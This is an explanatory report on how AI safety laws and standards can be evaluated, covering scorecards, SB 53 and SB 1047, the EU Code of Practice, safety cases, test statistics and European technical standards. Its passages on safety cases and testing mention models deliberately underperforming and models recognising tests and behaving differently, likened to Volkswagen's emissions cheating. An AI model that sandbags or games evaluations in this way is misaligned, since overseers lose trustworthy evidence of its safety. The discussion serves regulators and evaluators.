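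| Scorecard by Prabhakar and colleagues | Which powers, duties and rights are missing or vague | Whether anyone uses the powers or obeys the duties |
| *Comparing Apples to Oranges* | Which kinds of rules and sanctions other governments chose | How well those governments drafted them |
| OECD.AI Index | Where a country's AI policies and capacity lag behind those of other members | Which legal provision would fix the problem |
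| *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* | How a country's policies and conditions compare with those of 134 others | Whether the policies reduce harm |

### Whether graders agree

A grade is of little use if another careful reader would give a different one. Prabhakar and colleagues tell evaluators to score independently and calculate how far they agree before discussing their differences, but they leave that test to future work. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, the researchers settled differences in regular meetings, which produced a single answer but doesn't show how often they first disagreed.

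A similar task suggests how much scorecard evaluators might disagree. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) cites a project in which three law students independently sorted passages from company privacy policies into categories. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 across categories. Judging whether a provision is "clear" or "comprehensive" is probably harder than sorting passages by topic, so scorecard evaluators may agree less than the students did.

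Using AI models as graders could make scores more consistent without making them more accurate. In the same paper, three models agreed with one another at 0.86, but the researchers' AI classifications matched the students' majority view at only 0.63.

### How weights change the result

Prabhakar and colleagues give each category a fifth of the total. They divide that share equally among the category's criteria, and each criterion's share equally among its sub-criteria. A sub-criterion's weight thus depends on how many others share its criterion. Legal force is one of four sub-criteria under one of six criteria, so it counts for 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/120 of the total. The quality of the implementation plan is the only sub-criterion under its criterion, so it counts for 1/30. The three-point gap in legal force between the EU's Act and Singapore's framework would change the total by only 0.025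 points. Singapore could more than make that up by raising its implementation plan score by one point.

A detailed voluntary code can therefore outscore a short binding statute. Suppose a one-page statute gets a 5 each for legal force, monitoring, enforcement and penalties, while a long voluntary code gets a 2 for legal force and a 1 for each of the others. These differences put the statute ahead by about 0.14 points. But if the code gets a 4 and the statute a 2 for every stage of an AI system's life and every type of risk, the code gains 0.16 points and scores higher overall, provided they tie on everything else.

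That may be the right answer if companies follow the code, but the total doesn't measure whether they do. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category results and to ignore small differences in the total until someone has tested agreement and alternative weights. A legislator choosing between the code and the statute should consider legal force separately.

Under the same weights, a law that nobody can evaluate loses very little. The scorecard's measurability criterion covers quantifiable objectives, data collection and performance metrics. Illinois's Act states no purpose, so it would presumably get a 1 for quantifiable objectives. But the whole criterion counts for only 1/30 of the total, so a law with the lowest possible marks for measurability would lose just 0.13 points.

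Such choices can move a country many places in the ranking published by the *Global Index on Responsible AI*. An independent audit recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, for example by changing the weights. Even among the versions closest to the index's own method, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. China ranks 42nd, with a reported range of 40th to 72nd, and South Africa ranks 77th, with a range of 48th to 79th. Countries near the top and bottom moved less, and Norway's reported range includes only first place.

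But Norway's lead depends on a penalty that the audit left in place. The index cuts a country's score by 4% to 10% if researchers document government uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) gives the Netherlands an average of 77.2 across the index's five areas, compared with 75.3 for Norway. The penalty lowers the Dutch score to 69.5, which puts the country in fifth place. Without the penalty, both the Netherlands and France would rank above Norway.

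The penalty is reasonable because actual misuse is better evidence of how a government behaves than a policy document is. However, researchers can count only the cases that someone has made public, so a government that prevents journalists and campaigners from investigating its AI systems may keep a higher score than one that allows it.

### Finding gaps before anyone is hurt

Scoring a law on its text is useful because it can reveal a missing power before the gap does any damage. For example, an evaluator can already see that California's Department of Technology has no power to change SB 53's computing threshold, without waiting for a dangerous model to fall below it. This matters most for catastrophes, which are so rare that their absence proves little about whether a law works.

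Separate scores also help show what needs fixing. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a missing provision may require a new commitment, a vague one may require more detail, and an entry marked "not scorable" may require only better publication or translation.

Evaluators will find only the gaps they look for, and they can grade only what governments write down. They may mark down an agency that works well through informal contacts, but not a carefully drafted law that nobody enforces. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that later studies compare scores with enforcement records, incidents and complaints. Until someone does, there is no evidence that a country becomes safer when its score rises from 3 to 4.

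### What would count as adequate

Prabhakar and colleagues don't say what score on the scorecard would be good enough, so a legislator whose country scored 3.4 couldn't tell whether that was adequate. They also say that even a 5, the top score, doesn't mean that a policy is the best possible or will succeed.

This supports a broader argument that nobody has defined adequate AI regulation. Without a definition, the claim that regulation is falling behind the technology has no fixed meaning, and campaigners can't tell which laws are worth fighting for. The argument is right about the EU, California, New York and Illinois, none of which has set a value that counts as success. But the world doesn't necessarily need a single definition, because governments want different things from AI regulation. Each could set a pass mark for its own aims, as Britain promised to do with its thresholds for further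 intervention.

One proposal is to copy the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital. Their basic rule requires a bank to hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, worth at least 8% of its assets after adjusting for risk. A bank with $100 million in ordinary business loans needs $8 million in capital. If $5 million of the loans go bad, the shareholders bear the loss and depositors are safe. The rule turns the vague aim of keeping banks safe into a number an auditor can check. For AI, the equivalent might be minimum standards for a regulator's staffing and speed of investigation, or a maximum rate of incidents per hour of use.

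The analogy is useful in one respect, since a number fixed in advance makes failure hard to explain away. But capital protects depositors directly, because each extra dollar can absorb a dollar of losses, while an extra investigator might not prevent an accident. Bank regulators can also base their numbers on long records of loan losses, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

Even a good measure of one risk does not cover others. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, met its capital requirement in mid-2007 but needed emergency support from the Bank of England that September. It had relied on short-term borrowing from markets that froze, and the Basel rules did not yet set a minimum standard for the risk of losing such funding.

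The analogy is also flawed because a capital ratio tests whether a bank is safe enough, while staffing levels and investigation speeds test whether a regulator is doing its job. A closer equivalent for AI would be a limit on the risk a model may pose, which its developer would have to meet before releasing it.

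## Requiring developers to demonstrate safety

A limit on risk protects people only if someone has to show that a model is below it. In most dangerous industries, the company that wants to sell or run the product has to show this, since it knows the product best and earns money from it. A *safety demonstration* is a developer's evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to release or use. Good demonstrations would also help people judge whether an AI safety law works, because they would provide a risk estimate for each new model, which a count of published frameworks can't.

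### Describing, testing and showing

A law can require a developer to describe its safety practices, to test its models and report the results, or to show that a model's risk is below some limit. A developer that only has to describe its practices can comply by writing that it runs tests when it sees fit. One that only has to test and report can publish alarming results and still release the model. Only the third requirement makes the release depend on the evidence.

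| Law or proposal | What the developer must do | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force in California | Describe its practices, follow them and summarise its risk assessments | A promise in the developer's own framework |
| SB 1047, vetoed in California in 2024 | Test each model, keep detailed records and add safeguards | An "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Test to a stated standard and justify the release in writing | The developer's own finding that the risk is unacceptable |
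| Approval before release | Satisfy a regulator | The regulator's refusal |

SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe what they do, with some reporting. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must publish summaries that cover the results of their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. But each developer's own framework determines which assessments it must do, and nothing in the section forbids releasing a model after a bad result. A developer can set such a limit in its framework. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide from the AI evaluation group METR, put the maximum fine for breaking the framework's commitments at $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce a company's promise never to release a model above a certain danger threshold, but not a promise only to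 "consider" its test results.

California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but it did not become law. Its text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and could not have released the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

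The bill did not say what probability was unreasonable. It also prohibited dangerous releases but did not require developers to prove that a release was safe, so in a dispute the state would have had to show that it was dangerous. An earlier draft came closer to requiring proof. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes a "positive safety determination", which a developer could make if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or, allowing for a safety margin, came close to one. A developer that made this determination would have been exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

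Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in high-risk settings. SB 53 kept the focus on large models and dropped the ban on unsafe releases. The California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

Proposals in Washington have revived the idea of stopping a release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), it would allow a ban on a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. These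 figures nearly match those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but because the threat must be imminent, a model that might help somebody build a weapon in two years would probably not qualify.

An approval system requires the developer to show that the danger is absent, whereas a power to block leaves the government to find it. The Ban Superintelligence Act goes furthest toward requiring approval. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies would need permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence even to work on "advanced" AI, which the department's head would define. At the other end, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the draft Great American AI Act would give no agency a veto and would rely on private audits after training.

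The US government has also approved a model's release without a law requiring approval. In 2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the Trump administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. An executive order from the same year provides for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reports. No statute specified what OpenAI had to show, so nobody could check the decision against a legal standard.

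These differences matter most when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer's experts might disagree about whether a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and put the chance at 10%. Under SB 53, the developer could summarise the disagreement and release the model. Under SB 1047, it could have released the model and risked a lawsuit over whether a 10% risk was unreasonable. Under an approval system, the regulator could refuse approval until the evidence improved. That would protect the public from unconfirmed dangers, but it would also hold back harmless models whenever the tests were poor.

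### What the EU's code requires

The most demanding duty now in use is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts wrote the chapter to give developers of models with systemic risk a way to comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign. Kodama and Chen explain that a company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

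A signatory first identifies the risks its model could pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it develops scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with an *acceptance criterion*, the stated level of risk or test result at which a system counts as safe enough. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess it again.

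Before releasing a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement is unusually useful because it lets the AI Office watch for those conditions, such as someone finding a way to remove the model's safeguards.

The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples let officials see what the model did as well as how the developer scored it, but five will rarely reveal an uncommon failure. If 1% of outputs were dangerous, all five would look fine about 95% of the time.

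The chapter also sets standards for the tests. They must have *internal validity*, meaning the result reflects what the testers meant to measure, and *external validity*, meaning it also holds outside the test. Other people must be able to reproduce the results. Testers must also try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the relevant attackers would. A model that fails to break into a server in one attempt without tools might succeed with tools and a hundred attempts, so too little effort can make a model look safer than it is. The chapter suggests usually giving testers at least 20 business days.

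The AI Act requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of risks, but the European Commission accepts words such as "moderate" in place of numbers. This is the main weakness for someone evaluating the Act, because a company could report a "moderate" risk of cyberattacks two years running while the probability rose tenfold. Developers also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they set these criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release.

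A developer can also skip some of the work, including outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and the developer must have no reason to expect materially greater risk. Any model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The shortcut is sensible for minor models and will seldom apply to the most capable new ones, but it treats a lack of known problems as a demonstration of safety.

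Somebody also has to read the reports critically. The experts who led the drafting said the Commission's AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff, in a statement that accompanies *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. They had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's computing threshold.

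### A safety case from claim to decision

The EU report resembles a *safety case*, a structured argument that explicitly links evidence to a stated safety claim. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked outline of how a developer could argue that a frontier model lacks the abilities that would make its cyber risk unacceptable. The outline isn't about any particular model, so the details below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

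The developer starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model through our website does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks". This claim does not cover what would happen if someone stole the model and removed its safeguards, and it has no clear meaning until the developer defines "unacceptable".

The developer then argues for the claim by breaking it into smaller ones that somebody can check. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm. For instance, a novice might use it to attack a hospital, or an expert might use it to find software flaws faster. For each of these, the developer picks *proxy tasks*, which are safe exercises that stand in for the difficult steps of a real attack. The developer reasons that if the model can't do the exercise, it can't do the real step either.

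The evidence is the model's performance on those tasks. For example, it might complete 2 of 40, both easy, even with the tools an attacker would have. The developer also has to explain why that result supports the claim, because a low score on badly chosen tasks would not support it.

Then the developer looks for reasons to doubt its own case. The list of attack routes may be incomplete. The exercises may be harder than real attacks, or the testers may have given up too early. The model may have performed badly on purpose. The developer must answer each doubt, provide more evidence or admit that the doubt remains open.

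Finally, someone with the authority to stop the release decides whether the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion. That person needs to know how confident to be in the whole argument. But when Barrett, Fox, Krook and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a formal method from safety engineering to an argument that a model was incapable of serious cyber misuse, they found it hard to put a number on their confidence, although trying helped them improve the case.

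An argument can be weak even when every step looks strong. If a claim depends on three smaller claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With ten such claims, it is about 35%. This calculation assumes that the doubts are unrelated, but they may not be. For example, a model that deliberately underperformed in every test would undermine most of the steps at once.

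Arguments that a model is incapable of serious harm also stop working as models improve. Once a model has exploited previously unknown software flaws, as Singer and colleagues say some already have, its developer can no longer call it incapable of serious cyberattacks. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop people from misusing the model. Much of the evidence will be how often those safeguards failed in tests.

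### What 1,000 clean tests prove

If a developer tries 1,000 dangerous requests on its model and the model refuses every one, the true failure rate may still be above zero. If the model fails with probability *p* on each request, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance is less than 5% when *p* is above about 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

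A failure rate of 0.3%, the upper bound from the 1,000 tests, would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Developers often produce a large test set by rewording a small one. If 1,000 prompts consist of 50 requests in 20 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to the model, the developer has in effect run only 50 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6%, which allows nearly 600,000 failures in 10 million uses.

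A more serious problem arises when the tests don't resemble real use. Suppose a model never fails on single questions but fails in 5% of long conversations, which make up a tenth of its use. Tests that consist only of single questions will show no failures, however many are run. But in 10 million uses, the model will fail 50,000 times, well above the supposed maximum of 30,000. The bound holds only for requests drawn at random from the same population as the tests.

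Attackers are the extreme case because they choose their requests to cause failures. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of working, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from each attempt and share what works, so their real odds may be better. For a risk such as help with a biological weapon, where one success could be catastrophic, an average failure rate is a poor measure of how safe the public is. An evaluator would learn more by measuring how much time, skill and money a team of expert testers needed to defeat the safeguards.

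### Can tests before release assure safety?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that no set of benchmarks can currently guarantee how a model will behave after release. They compare AI with cars. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 kilometres an hour, engineers can expect it to do so at lower speeds, because they understand the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model gives one answer rather than another. A model can pass a test by picking up on accidental patterns in the questions, and a tiny change in wording can then produce a different answer.

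To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 versions that differed only in formatting and the instructions around the request. They gave every version to 11 models and had another AI model grade the 35,200 responses. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, or eight of the 160 requests. Mixtral 8x7B's score varied by as much as 20 points. Some models refused a request for help with suicide or drug smuggling in one version and complied in another.

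The experiment is good evidence against relying on a single wording, but weaker evidence against testing before release, because the researchers found the failures by testing variations that a developer could also have tested before launch. The models were also fairly small and had freely available weights. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in frontier models.

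The comparison with cars also sets a stricter standard than regulators apply elsewhere. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Regulators can approve a drug based on trials without fully understanding how it works, because the trial patients resemble later patients and doctors keep watching for side effects afterwards. AI developers could similarly test models under conditions that resemble later use and keep monitoring them after release. But models, unlike drugs, have adversaries who try to make them harmful, so regulators can learn less about a model from a clean benchmark result than about a drug from a clean trial.

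Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators require human oversight and audits of real-world outputs for high-risk applications, and warnings for other applications. Their plan suits a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis, where a doctor can catch a mistake. It offers little protection against someone using a general-purpose model to build a weapon, because the person overseeing the model is the one misusing it, and an audit might come too late. For catastrophic misuse, regulators need some evidence of safety before release, even if it is imperfect.

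Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) try to improve that evidence in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and agree that current ones are an inadequate basis for declaring a model safe to deploy. Of the 210, 81% test only for known risks with predetermined prompts, 79% reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass rate, and 68% use isolated single exchanges. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm.

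Several of their ten recommendations directly address the objections in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Benchmark designers should state which risks they have left out, test for new kinds of failure as well as known ones, and draw on real conversations. They should record the exact model version, settings and prompts so that others can repeat the test. They should also report how uncertain the results are and add a safety margin, treating the failure rate in the test as the minimum for real use.

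Another recommendation is to combine test results with data on how often people make each kind of request. For each category of request, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the category's share of real requests. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column of the table below applies their formula.

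| Category | Refusal rate in the test | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the expected failures differ by a factor of about 800. (The paper's printed figures for the last two categories, equivalent to 1,150 and 120, don't follow from its formula and wrongly put violence ahead of sexual content.) The method still assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, which Stanovsky and colleagues dispute. It also counts every failure equally, so a regulator would need to weight the results by severity before concluding that sexual content was the bigger problem.

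A model's total harm also depends on how many people use it, so a model could stay below a legal limit on failure rates while its total harm grew with its popularity. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from the OpenAI model, largely because far more teenagers use OpenAI's chatbot. The estimate is rough because it relies on assumptions about usage and on an AI grader that agreed exactly with expert judgments on only 77% of a sample of 30 items.

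These improvements would replace a misleading pass mark with a defensible estimate. They wouldn't provide the guarantee that Stanovsky and colleagues find missing, and a law that required one would in effect ban every frontier model. Legislators therefore have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and for which harms.

### Reliability, and models that notice the test

A model can look more dependable in one attempt than it is over many. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of refusing a dangerous request each time someone makes it. If testers make 500 such requests once each, the model will refuse about 98% of them. If they make each request ten times and count only those that the model refuses every time, the score falls to about 82%, assuming the attempts are independent.

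The stricter scoring rule, which counts a request as passed only if the model handles it safely on every try, is better for safety. A model that refuses four times to explain how to make a nerve agent and explains it the fifth time has failed, although it would probably pass a test with only one try. A regulator could ask for both the average result and the share of requests that the model handled safely every time.

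Repeating tests won't help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that AI models can suspect they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This threatens the whole safety case, since the suspicion could affect every test in the same direction.

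Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. The cars passed in the laboratory, but American researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. An AI model might also learn to behave differently in tests, even if nobody intended it, and regulators can check for this in the same way, by comparing test results with behaviour in real use. The EU's code already requires developers to minimise the risk that models deceive their testers, and to keep gathering information about models after release. The AI Office could go further and ask each developer to publish the failure rate from its tests beside the rate in a privacy-protected sample of real use, graded in the same way. A large gap would show that the tests were a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

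## Technical standards and limits on acceptable risk

A published failure rate shows whether an AI system is safe enough only if someone has decided what rate is acceptable. Most AI laws use general phrases instead. For example, the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but does not specify whether hiring software that misjudges 5% of applicants would meet that requirement. Legislators expected *technical standards*, documents in which experts agree on how to build, test or manage something, to supply the detail.

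### From a legal phrase to a test

EU law has long used technical standards to turn safety rules for ordinary products into tests. Toys for children under three must not pose a choking risk, and a European standard specifies a test for this using a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide. If the toy, or any piece that comes off it, fits entirely inside, the toy fails. Anyone with the cylinder can repeat the test and get the same result.

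*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act is modeled on these product safety rules. According to *Making digital regulation work* (2025), legislators deliberately kept the high-risk requirements abstract and left it to industry experts to make them more prescriptive.

The Commission starts the process by sending a *standardisation request* to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes a draft. National members and other interested parties comment on it during the *enquiry* stage, and the members then normally hold a formal vote. If they approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC publish it.

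A published standard gains legal effect only when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, making it a *harmonised standard*. The Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then work out and defend its own way of complying.

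In practice, the standard largely determines what the legal phrase means, so people need to read the standard to judge how meaningful a compliance rate is.

### The state of the European standards

The European Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, to be delivered by April 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published documents from their AI committee, including background reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

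| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised since October 2026 | A process |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent for comment in May 2026 | A process |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft, sent for comment in May 2026 | Design and record-keeping requirements |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development | Ways to choose, measure and report performance |
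| prEN 18281 and prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating image and language systems | In development | Test methods |

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires companies that supply high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything" and describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A maker of hiring software would need, among other things, a written procedure for testing the software, someone responsible for the tests and records of the results. An inspector can check all of these, but the company could have excellent records of a test that was too easy, so following EN 18286 is little evidence of how many applicants the software treats unfairly. The Act's separate requirements on data and accuracy are supposed to address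 unfair treatment, but the standards for those requirements aren't ready.

The risk management standard is also mainly about process. Article 9 of the Act requires a company to identify the risks of its system, reduce them and make sure that what remains is "judged to be acceptable", a judgement the company makes itself. Medical device makers have worked under a similar standard, ISO 14971, for many years. It requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them consistently, but doesn't supply the criteria.

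The standards on evaluating image and language systems are the closest to the toy cylinder. For a speech transcription system, a tester might play recordings, compare the transcript with what the speakers said and count the wrong words per hundred. The tester could repeat this with background noise to check *robustness*, or whether the system keeps working when conditions change. If two companies use the same method, a buyer can compare their scores. The buyer still has to decide whether a score is good enough for the intended use. Five wrong words per hundred might be fine for meeting notes but dangerous for prescriptions. The main AI Act standards apply to every sector, so they are unlikely to set a single accuracy figure that systems must reach.

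### Speed and its costs

CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by shortening their procedure. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a delayed draft that does well in the enquiry would skip the formal vote, and the committee would leave any comments for the next version. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the changes could weaken consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

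Leaving comments for later is risky when a document defines a test. If a commenter notices that a method understates errors for people with strong accents, companies could still use it for years and benefit from the presumption of conformity. EN 18286 went through a formal vote after all, which closed in June 2026, according to the *Artificial intelligence* page of the standards retailer iTeh Standards. The drafts that went out for comment in May 2026 could still skip the formal vote.

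Outsiders have also found it hard to see who is making these choices. According to a case file of the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, one complainant questioned which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the backgrounds of the committee's experts are. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on November 27, 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to act. Openness matters more here than for most engineering standards because how large a gap in rejection rates between ethnic groups is acceptable is a political question, and technical skill doesn't qualify anyone to settle it alone.

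### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The missing standards helped delay the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act and took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
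| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |

The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay: standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. According to its preamble, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified, and countries might have applied the rules differently from one another.

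The need for comparable measurements is another good reason to wait. Without a shared method, one company might report the share of all applicants its software judged correctly, while another reported only the share of qualified applicants its software accepted. Officials couldn't compare these figures, and each company could choose the measure that made its product look best.

The case against the postponement is that people go without the protections for another 16 months, or 12 for AI in regulated products, because two private organisations missed their deadlines. Standards are also voluntary, so the rules could have applied without them. Some of the postponed duties hardly depend on a standard. For example, certain organisations must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, which they could do with a questionnaire from the AI Office.

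The delay also has a lasting effect on which systems the rules cover. A company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies after the rules begin, without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes. For several years, high-risk systems that must meet the requirements will operate alongside exempt ones, and officials who count incidents without separating the two groups will learn little about whether the rules work.

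Legislators can act without a standard, as they did in the same amendment. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material depicting children, because such systems have come into wide use since the Act passed. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A tester could count how many of 10,000 attempts produce it, but the law doesn't specify whether ten would be too many.

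On balance, the delay was easier to defend for accuracy and robustness requirements, where figures mean little without a common method of measurement, than for duties such as rights assessments. Legislators could have treated the two separately but delayed the whole package.

Lawmakers rejected the Commission's proposal to tie the start date to the arrival of standards and other support, and chose fixed dates instead. This removes the incentive to deliver standards late again, but the schedule is tight. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page lists May 30, 2027, as the planned publication date for the logging standard. EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal, going by the dates in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will have about three months to use it before the rules apply. If standards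 are late, the Act lets the Commission write *common specifications*, which give the same presumption of conformity as the standards.

### What ISO and NIST documents measure

Companies can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, without waiting for a European one. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation writes an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls from a list and explains why it left any out, and reviews the results regularly. An outside body can then audit and certify the organisation.

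The certificate covers the management system, so two companies could both hold one even if the first company's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 1% of conversations and the second company's in 0.01%. The certificate is still useful, since a company without records or clear responsibilities probably won't notice a problem that occurs in 1% of conversations.

The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is looser. NIST divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation selects its own metrics, tests its system in conditions like those of real use and records what it can't measure. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the framework is voluntary and that NIST still maintains it. NIST doesn't certify organisations that follow it, and the framework expressly lets each organisation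 set its own *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk it will accept.

NIST's more recent guidance deals more directly with the models themselves. Its draft AI 800-2, from early 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. It explains how to decide what to measure, choose a suitable benchmark, run it and report the results so that others can interpret them. A companion report, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and those questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, its accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. A regulator with a pass mark of 88% couldn't be confident that the model had passed.

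| Document | What someone examines | What a good outcome establishes |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | A company's quality management for high-risk AI | Presumed compliance with the quality management duty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certificate for the process |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Whatever the organisation chooses to measure | No certificate |
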